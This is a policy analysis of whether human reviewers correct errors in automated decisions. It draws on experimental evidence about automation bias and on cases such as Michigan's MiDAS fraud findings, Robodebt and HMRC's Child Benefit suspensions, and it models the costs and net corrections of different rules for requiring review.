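A weak check can be worse than none if it encourages people to use a system more. Suppose an army lets a targeting program choose only 100 strikes, and ten hit the wrong people. The army then adds an officer who stops four in ten of the mistaken strikes. Because it feels safer, the army lets the program propose 200 strikes. At the same error rate, 20 of them are wrong. The officer stops eight and the other 12 go ahead, which is two more than before the army added the officer.

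A "legal effects" rule would extend the same weakness to many more decisions, most of them less grave. Under Green's test, an agency could fully automate some of these, such as starting a pension at a fixed age, even though they change a person's legal position. The test would also forbid some uses that either rule allows once a human signs off, including police facial recognition. For all other uses, the agency would have to show that its reviewers catch mistakes before it could rely on them. If they can't, it would have to change the process or stop using the software.

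## Evidence on whether human reviewers correct machine errors

Ben Green and Aziz Huq both doubt that human review improves a machine's output. Researchers have tested parts of this view on doctors, judges, recruiters, bankers and social workers, with very mixed results. Reviewers who have only the information the machine used often miss its mistakes. Some who had their own information, including staff at a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, caught many of them.

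Automation bias can make reviewers follow bad advice or overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag. The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject good advice. A reviewer who overruled the machine every time would reverse all its errors but also all its correct decisions, so judging whether review helps requires knowing both how often reviewers correct errors and how often they overturn correct decisions.

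Many experiments also test whether AI improves the decisions of people who would otherwise work alone. Legislators considering a human review requirement face a slightly different question, which is whether adding a person improves a machine's decisions. A doctor using an AI system can make more accurate diagnoses than a doctor working alone, but less accurate ones than the system working alone.

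### Combining people with AI

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which analyses 1,955 experimental results on generative AI from 420 peer-reviewed papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, so a typical result with AI would beat about 70% of the results without it.

Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI working alone. In these, the person and the AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

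This repeats an older finding. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments, mostly with earlier kinds of AI, and found a loss of 0.23 from combining people with AI. The result depended on who was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

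Huq's suspicion of reviewers therefore seems justified only for tasks that software does better than people. To find out whether this is true of its own decisions, an agency has to test its staff and its software separately on the same cases.

The results also varied enormously around the averages. The experiments in the 2026 analysis range from decisions to creative work, and some measured speed instead of accuracy. Most participants had AI as a helper and didn't have to approve or reject its decisions. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

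### Doctors and wrong advice

The most direct tests of what people do when a machine is wrong come from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then again with a language model's answer in front of them, producing 736 pairs of responses. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted the model's correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the bad advice 64.6% of the time and gave up a correct answer about one time in three.

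When the physicians thought at least one cited source supported the model's answer, they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% when they saw no such support. They also accepted correct advice more often (77% versus 34%). The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have called a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. The result is still worrying for public agencies, because a conscientious agency would ask its software for well-referenced recommendations.

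Explanations can also help people find errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered from 27.5% of its errors. With an explanation written by a language model, they recovered from 47.5%, which is still less than half. They also agreed with the AI more often when it was right (89.2%, up from 62.5%), and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

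The difference may be that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises similar earlier research, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. If a refusal of housing benefit is wrong because a payslip is missing from the file, even a clear explanation of the software's reasons won't reveal the mistake.

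*AI Consilium* (2026) reports an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Giving the clinicians visual explanations of what had influenced the AI did not remove the effect.

Some of the worst figures come from an older mammography experiment recounted in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. With a wrong suggestion, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Very experienced readers did better but still got most of these cases wrong, with 45.5% correct, down from 82.3%. No hospital would knowingly use a system that is wrong 30% of the time, and it is hard to say which way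 this error rate distorts the result, since people may trust a more accurate system more and look less carefully for its rare mistakes.

A recent pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a milder effect. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led them to change their minds about whether the figure was above 25%. They corrected 29 mistakes and made 38 new ones, so about 7% of all assessments went from right to wrong. The numbers are small, and the analysis of these changes is only descriptive.

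None of these experiments shows whether the doctor improves on the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2024 trial in which physicians' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. By 2026, doctors seem to have benefited more from AI. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But the trial did not show that doctors with AI outperformed the AI alone.

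### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory program

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In summer 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well or repaid a lot.

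The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. The first had no AI, and the second had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The third had advice from a "generic" program that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The instructions warned the third group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either program. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair program, they no longer favoured women, but their bias over nationality remained. With the generic program, they discriminated against women and Italians. The program's bias affected their choices despite a warning and full freedom to disagree.

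However, the professionals didn't follow either program very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A program deciding alone would always have chosen the applicant with the higher grade, so the professionals probably reduced the effect of the biased program. They ignored the fair program just as often, so they don't seem to have been recognising discrimination. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever program they had.

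The experiment was limited because the professionals saw only a table of six characteristics, could not interview anyone or read a CV, and the "job" was adding numbers. But in follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's EU Policy Lab concluded that individual oversight is insufficient and that organisations should monitor the results of decisions people make with AI.

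*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets in 3.9%. The cadets' training or experience may have protected them from automation bias, but it did not make them more willing to accept good advice. They were students in a survey experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how officers would treat a list of targets during a war.

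### Judges with risk scores

American judges often decide shortly after an arrest whether to release someone without payment or require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out of jail. Many courts give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a simple formula that uses age and eight facts about criminal history to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the formula in Dane County, Wisconsin. A coin-flip procedure determined whether the judge saw the score in each case. The data cover 1,891 first arrests, and a preprint with the same title (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes them more fully. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the trial the first randomised field trial of how such scores affect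 judicial decisions.

Seeing the score made the judge agree with it slightly more often, in about 75% of cases instead of 70%, but did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. The score was generally harsher than the judge, and following it alone would have meant requiring bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge, but it dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer models might do better.

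The researchers couldn't count all the judge's mistakes because, when a judge requires bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. But the judge saw the score only in randomly chosen cases, so they could still calculate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without it. No case was decided by the score alone, so they could calculate only a range of possible results for how the score alone would compare with the judge. They also used interim data and describe their analysis as an illustration of the method.

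This is one of the best results available for supporters of human decisions, because a judge with full authority did better than the software. However, the researchers found that the judge's decisions to overrule the score were not necessarily correct, so the result isn't evidence that judges are good at spotting the score's mistakes.

The same formula had a different effect in Utah. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe a trial there in *Triage Score*, with data on 9,855 first arrests. Utah's judges were harsher than the score's recommendations. They required bail, although the score favoured release, in 52.7% of the cases where they didn't see the score and 46.1% of the cases where they did.

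The worse one thinks it is to demand bail unnecessarily, the more this looks like an improvement. Either way, the trial undermines the assumption that the human is more merciful than the machine. Utah's judges made these decisions from paper files without a hearing, usually with only the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history they looked up. The judge in Wisconsin held a hearing. This might explain part of the difference between the two trials, although the counties differ in many other ways.

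### A child abuse hotline

Child protection workers decide which reports of abuse to investigate, often with little information. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) describe a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which workers had an algorithm's risk estimate for some decisions. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children.

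The workers did not simply follow the scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to other information about the family. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers with the algorithm would make fairer and more efficient decisions than the algorithm alone. They simulated this comparison because no responsible agency would let software dismiss reports of abuse for an experiment.

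A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment on whether reviewers correct machine errors. In August 2016, the county gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 by predicting, for example, whether the child will end up in care. The county later discovered that the tool had received wrong data and displayed some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones, using records of 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

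Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. After visiting the families, investigators offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests that staff had noticed real danger.

Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked the most serious reports for compulsory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. They closed 34% of all the marked reports and 43% of those the tool had marked by mistake. The difference shows that they could detect the error to some extent, but they still investigated 57% of the reports marked by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, because the score was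 only one factor in the decision.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff succeeded mainly because they could hear the call and look up the family's records themselves, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. The staff had also learned to do the job before the tool arrived, so people hired later might not do as well. Later research on the same tool, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that its decisions alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced this bias by overruling it.

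The study is retrospective, and many of the scores were only slightly wrong. It also concerns mistakes that a person can see by opening the database the program misread. It doesn't show that the same staff could tell when a correctly calculated prediction would turn out to be wrong, which is the harder task Green has in mind. But the hotline is the closest real case to the child whose call the software wrongly closes, and a human who had listened to the call made a large difference there.

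### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's experience gives a rough comparison between software working alone and software with some human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties, which could reach 400%. The agency later re-examined every fraud penalty from this period that nobody had appealed, 62,784 in all. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for the two kinds of case:

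| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of those the program decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency did not assign cases at random, though, so the investigators may have received easier ones. Their cases also included contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). This gave them an advantage over the program, because most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received too much money but had not intended to cheat, and it is hard to learn what someone intended without talking to them.

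Even an error rate of 44% means that nearly half of the people accused of fraud after an investigator looked at their case were innocent of it, so the investigator was not much of a safeguard. Bad data may be one reason. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* cites records showing that the program often lacked information because of a fault in importing it. An investigator who relied on the same incomplete file would have repeated the mistake.

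The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier, smaller review, which covered about 22,000 computer-only cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The figure is therefore not the error rate for everyone the system accused, although an explainer on the scandal from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) appears to treat it that way.

Michigan also shows how little a right of appeal can achieve. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. The agency eventually reversed around 44,000 of the remaining findings, or 70% of them. Most of the people it had wrongly accused either had not appealed or had not received a decision. This is much worse than the housing example, in which 25 of 100 wrongly refused people complained.

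The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and a later state law required human verification. Some of the victims won a $20 million settlement nearly nine years after the events, according to the Ford School. The 44% figure is a good reason to doubt that the law is enough by itself, since an investigator had already verified those findings in some sense.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

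Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the standard example of an agency removing human checks. Officers previously investigated differences between the income welfare recipients reported and the income in their tax records, for instance by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, software compared the two and often calculated a debt by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year.

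Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits. The software would average this income over the year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, and generate a demand to repay benefits the person had been entitled to while earning nothing. Recipients had to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government conceded in court in 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on such averages alone, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. The unlawful debts affected more than 400,000 people.

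An officer with the payslips could have seen the mistake at once, so Robodebt is good evidence that human checks can matter a great deal. It doesn't show that putting an officer back at the end of the process would have been enough, because the averaging was a deliberate policy. If managers had told officers to accept the averages and given them a few minutes for each file, the officers would probably have approved most of the debts anyway.

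Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013, it used a program that scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined the high-scoring applications by hand. According to a 2021 Amnesty International report, the program gave them no information about why an application had scored high.

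Officials demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Requiring a human decision in each case would not have helped these families, because officials already decided each case.

The affair is weaker evidence about automation bias than people sometimes suggest. The software selected people for investigation, but officials imposed the repayments, under a harsh reading of the law that the courts accepted for years. Even if the officials had recognised every misleading risk score, they would have ruined families who came to their attention in other ways.

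### Conditions for effective review

The evidence from real agencies is strongest for the value of independent information. The Allegheny staff could hear the call, and Michigan's investigators had contact with the claimant. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers similar evidence, as it found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. But this is a correlation, and none of the studies above randomly assigned which reviewers received extra information. An agency could easily test this by having a random half of its reviewers phone the applicant while the other half see only the file, then comparing how many mistakes each group found.

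*Stuck on Suggestions* tested the effect of time pressure directly. Hurried experts gave up correct assessments for wrong ones no more often than experts with enough time (about 7% in both cases), but their estimates were further from the truth. This was one small experiment on a short visual task, so it is weak evidence about someone who has 72 seconds to read a file that needs 12 minutes. Older studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure can increase over-reliance.

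The effort needed to correct an error also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. Many offices accidentally discourage officials from overruling software, for example by letting them accept a recommendation with one click but requiring three paragraphs to reject it. An agency could require a short reason for either decision.

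A reviewer can't correct a decision without the authority to change it, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment shows that authority isn't sufficient, since those recruiters and bankers could choose whomever they liked. Reviewers may correct more errors if they also have a reason to care about the result. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when checking it was more worthwhile for them, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an older finding that people who must answer for their decisions show less automation bias.

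Feedback is the condition with the least evidence. The recruiters and bankers complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, but the experiment did not test whether this would help. In many jobs the data don't exist. A judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done, and an employer rarely hears how a rejected applicant did elsewhere. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that people may disagree about what the right answer was, for instance because they define fairness in hiring differently. The paper suggests that, for now, expert testimony may be the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision.

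Agencies can partly avoid this problem by planting files with known mistakes among the real ones and telling reviewers afterwards which they missed. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. This method works only for mistakes that someone knows how to create, such as a wrong income figure, but such mistakes caused much of the trouble in Michigan.

Experiments have also tested having people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* and *Is That Clear?* both cite research in which this or similar ways of making people think first reduced over-reliance, though users tended to like them less. Deciding first does not eliminate over-reliance. The pathology experts had already made their own estimates, and they still abandoned 38 correct assessments after seeing the AI's advice.

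Having officials decide before they see the machine's answer saves little or no staff time, so it makes most sense where a wrong decision would do serious harm and the official has evidence beyond the software's data. If the two answers differ, a second person could review the case without knowing which answer was the machine's.

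## Which decisions each threshold covers and what review would cost

Even good reviewers can read only a limited number of files, and the wording of the rule that requires review determines how many they receive. At a benefits agency, reviewers would receive almost no files under a rule about life and death, but could receive nearly every decision the agency makes under a rule about legal effects.

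### Ten decisions under four triggers

The table applies the literal wording of each trigger to ten decisions, ignoring exceptions and which statute governs which field. The second trigger is UNESCO's adopted wording. The third is the phrase used in both Article 22 of the GDPR and Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The last is Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee a system but not to decide each case.

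| Decision | Life and death | Irreversible or difficult to reverse | Legal or similarly significant effect | EU high-risk list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | No, without a death penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit stopped | Rarely | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud flag | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Visa refused | Rarely | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Credit refused | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
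| Job application rejected | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Medical cover refused | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Partly |
| Account suspended | No | Disputed | Disputed | Work accounts only |
| Parking fine | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tax refund approved | No | No | Yes | No |

Most disputes about irreversibility concern the person's circumstances. A student refused a visa can apply again, but perhaps not before term starts, and someone refused a visa to visit a dying parent may not be able to try again in time. A rejected job applicant can look elsewhere, but that job has gone to someone else.

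Medical cover is the only entry that could reasonably count as life-and-death, because refusing a scan occasionally leads to a death. Annex III has gaps here too. It lists software that decides on public health benefits or prices health insurance, but apparently not software that refuses an individual claim on a private policy.

Suspending an account can take away a driver's livelihood or merely block a forgotten social media profile. Uber and the Dutch regulator are still arguing about how long a driver's suspension must last before it is significant. Annex III covers the driver's account because its employment category includes ending a self-employed person's contract, but it doesn't cover an ordinary bank account.

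The fraud flag is the hardest entry to classify, because a flag alone changes nobody's legal position. It is little more than a tip-off if an investigator then examines the case from scratch. But if the agency stops payments the same day, the flag has largely determined the outcome, and a court that followed the *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores might treat the flag itself as the decision.

HMRC, Britain's tax authority, came close to this in 2025. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC used Home Office flight records to find parents who seemed to have moved abroad while still claiming Child Benefit. It opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October and immediately suspended each claimant's payments. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, had made each suspension. If the staff's involvement was meaningful,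 the British safeguards for automated decisions did not apply to any of these cases, although each had a legal effect.

The broad trigger can therefore cover less than it seems to. The ICO cites a count by the legal charity Public Law Project, which found at least 55 automated tools in British public authorities in November 2025. Ten of them made decisions affecting people's legal rights or entitlements, or decisions of similar weight, though those ten may well handle a large share of the cases.

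### Trivial fines and serious harms

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal rights or obligations, however minor the change. A £60 parking fine counts because the driver now owes money, and a tax refund counts because the taxpayer gains a right to be paid.

Some much worse outcomes have no legal effect. Suppose a housing office's software puts a family 400th on a waiting list when it should have been 40th. The family keeps its legal right to apply for housing but will spend years longer in a damp flat. A lender that refuses a loan takes away nothing the applicant was entitled to. When software closes a call to a child abuse hotline, the child loses no legal right and may not be the person the software was scoring.

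The words "similarly significant" are meant to cover such cases, and they probably cover the waiting list and certainly some loans. But someone has to argue that the effect is significant, whereas the parking fine qualifies automatically. Global Partners Digital's wording, which adds "serious human rights implications", would fit the hotline call better but would still include the fine.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

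Covering a decision does some good only if the reviewers improve it. Let *e* be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, *s* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. For each decision they review, they remove *e* × *s* errors on average and add (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review therefore makes the decisions more accurate only if

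*e* × *s* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

People who design review schemes tend to forget *f*, but the ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on AI, warns that reviewers can introduce errors "which would not have existed otherwise".

The numbers in this example are all assumptions. A benefits agency's software makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and gets 30,000 of them wrong. It makes 20,000 of those errors in its 200,000 adverse decisions and the other 10,000 in its 800,000 approvals. Reviewers catch 60% of errors, wrongly change 1% of correct decisions, and take ten minutes per case. When review happens only on request, 10% of people with a wrong decision ask for it, as do 1% of everyone else.

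| Rule | Cases reviewed | Errors removed | Errors added | Net corrections | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every decision | 1,000,000 | 18,000 | 9,700 | 8,300 | 166,667 |
| Review adverse decisions | 200,000 | 12,000 | 1,800 | 10,200 | 33,333 |
| Review on request | 12,700 | 1,800 | 97 | 1,703 | 2,117 |
| Review life-and-death decisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewing every decision takes five times as long as reviewing only the adverse ones, and it corrects fewer errors overall. Approvals contain so few errors that reviewers introduce more (7,900) than they remove (6,000), and reviewing them takes the agency 133,333 hours.

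Review on request uses staff time most efficiently, with one net correction for every hour and a quarter of work, compared with one for about every 20 hours when staff review everything. But it leaves more than 28,000 people with a wrong decision. The net gain of 1,703 corrections is also a generous estimate, because it rests on the assumption that people who were wrongly paid ask for a review as often as people who were wrongly refused. If only people with an adverse decision ask, the net gain is about 1,180.

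Under the life-and-death rule, reviewers would correct no errors here, because none of these decisions would count as a matter of life and death. The rule's supporters could fairly answer that reviewers could spend the time saved on graver cases elsewhere, which this example leaves out.

The results are sensitive to how good the reviewers are:

| Errors caught (*s*) | Correct decisions changed (*f*) | Net, every decision | Net, adverse decisions | Net, on request |
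|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 19,150 | 15,100 | 2,350 |
| 60% | 1% | 8,300 | 10,200 | 1,700 |
| 30% | 1% | −700 | 4,200 | 800 |
| 60% | 3% | −11,100 | 6,600 | 1,510 |
| 30% | 4% | −29,800 | −1,200 | 510 |

When software is right 97% of the time, *f* matters far more than *s*. If staff review everything, catching one more error in every hundred corrects 300 more decisions, but spoiling one more correct decision in every hundred adds 9,700 errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors do net harm once *f* passes about 1.9%. If they review only adverse decisions, which are wrong more often, the limit is about 6.7%. Checking the approvals as well is worthwhile only with the excellent reviewers in the top row, and even then the agency needs five times the staff.

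An *f* of 1% may be optimistic. In the experiment with law school test questions, people rejected about 11% of the AI's correct answers even when they could see an explanation. At that rate, checking every adverse decision would add about 7,800 more errors than it removed. An agency could keep *f* low by letting reviewers reverse a refusal only when they can point to a fact the software got wrong or didn't have. That would probably lower *s* a little too, but the arithmetic suggests that the benefit of a lower *f* would usually outweigh this loss.

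### Reviewing only adverse decisions

All these totals give every error equal weight. If wrongful refusals count for more than wrongful payments, checking adverse decisions looks much better, because it mostly corrects wrongful refusals. Checking approvals looks worse, because the 7,900 errors it adds are all refusals of people who should have been paid.

Some laws already draw this distinction. According to the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, Britain's rule for police data applies to a decision that has an "adverse legal effect" or significantly affects the person. The word "adverse" would remove the approved tax refund from the third column of the table above but leave the parking fine, so a legislature would still need a list of exempt decisions or a minimum amount.

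The word "adverse" also needs a definition. An American health insurer that approves ten of the 14 therapy sessions a doctor ordered has refused the patient four. In private Medicare plans, 27% of refusals in 2024 were partial ones like this, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF. A sensible rule would treat any decision that gives people less than they asked for as adverse.

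In areas such as parole and child-welfare hotline calls, by contrast, decisions that favour the prisoner or the parents most need checking, because a mistake could lead to someone else's death.

A wrong approval can also cause harm later. Most errors and fraud in Child Benefit arise because parents haven't reported a change, and the National Audit Office notes that HMRC might have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. An overpayment can therefore grow for years before anyone asks for the money back. An agency can guard against this by reviewing a random sample of approvals rather than all of them. In the example, a sample of 8,000 would take 1,333 hours to review and contain about 100 errors, enough to show roughly how common they are and perhaps why they happen.

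### What a check costs

Official estimates of the cost of review are scarce. The ICO's draft assessment lists handling people's requests as a continuing cost of automated decisions but gives no figure. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's impact assessment for the British reform, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), includes a small estimate from the Home Office. It covers only cases in which the police review an automated decision themselves because telling the suspect would reveal the investigation.

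London's Metropolitan Police said comparing two records to see if they belong to the same person takes up to a minute, while a case with several pieces of data takes 15 to 30 minutes. The Home Office priced staff time at £20.66 an hour, including overheads, so a 15-minute review costs about £5.17. With an estimated 810 cases across the UK each year, and reviews in 90% of them, the annual total is about £4,200. The highest estimate is £20,700.

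Review costs this little because there are so few cases. At the same hourly rate and ten minutes per case, reviewing every decision would cost the benefits agency above about £3.4 million a year, or £415 per net correction. Reviewing only adverse decisions would cost about £690,000, or £68 per net correction, and reviewing on request about £44,000, or £26 per net correction. Even £415 is less than many people would lose through a wrongly stopped benefit. But ten minutes is hardly enough to phone someone and read what they send. If each case took an hour, all these costs would be six times as high.

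Reviewing first can also take too long. The police told the Home Office that if a person has to check a match with a watchlist of suspects before officers respond, the check may finish too late for them to act.

For HMRC, the obstacle was finding people who could do the job. In a 2024 pilot of the Child Benefit scheme, experienced staff checked each travel-data match against payroll records before contacting anyone, and dropped the case if the parent was evidently still working in Britain. This removed 527 of the 4,183 matches. HMRC suspended payments to the rest, and 1,411 of those people turned out to be eligible. If everyone the check removed was also eligible, it caught about 27% of the people the travel data had wrongly flagged.

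That is a mediocre *s*, but nearly half of the matches were wrong, so the check was still worth having. HMRC nevertheless dropped it before the full launch in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available, and it judged the payroll records too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. At ten minutes a case and the Home Office's hourly rate, checking all 23,794 people would have cost about £82,000. HMRC estimates that the enquiries saved £60 million.

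By April 2026, HMRC had found 38% of the 23,794 people ineligible. Another 59%, or 14,156 people, had either shown that they were eligible or passed a simpler payroll check that HMRC brought back in late October, after the complaints began. The simpler check alone restored payments to 5,327 people, who would not have lost them if HMRC had run it first. The 59% may be somewhat too high, because HMRC also began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of proof.

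Skipping the check may have saved HMRC less work than it hoped, since its staff answered more than 22,500 calls from the people affected, almost one for every enquiry. Some parents had received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it checked payroll records first and gave parents a month to reply before suspending payments. It also began with 50 new enquiries a week, compared with as many as 5,200 the previous October.

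### How many people appeal, and how many win

The assumption that only 10% of wrongly treated people ask for a review is not far from the American data on health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people on Medicare, the public health programme for older and disabled Americans. In 2024, according to KFF, their insurers decided 52.8 million requests to approve treatment in advance and fully or partly refused 4.1 million of them. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

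| Type of request | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Traditional Medicare, selected services, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

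The three middle rows come from government inspectors' findings, summarised in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). None of the figures separates refusals that software proposed from those a clinician reached unaided, so they measure how appeals work more than how well software decides.

About 380,000 of the refusals in 2024 were reversed on appeal, in whole or in part, and another 3.6 million were never appealed. Nobody knows how many of those 3.6 million were wrong. The share is probably well below 80%, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But if only one in ten was wrong, that would be 360,000 wrong refusals, nearly as many as were reversed on appeal.

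The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* raises the same concern about nursing care. It examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024 and concluded that some patients had initially been denied care they needed. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that patients appealed. Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests from nursing home residents, but 11% of those from everyone else.

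A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. The doctor may have left a document out of the original request and sent it with the appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to reverse their own refusals, because any refusal they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public quality rating.

Newer figures are consistent with that explanation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in private Medicaid plans and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review. The plans also differ in other ways, and the figures aren't directly comparable with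 those for 2024. Still, a legislature that wants reviewers to take appeals seriously could adopt automatic outside review at little cost, because it applies only to the cases that the first reviewer rejects.

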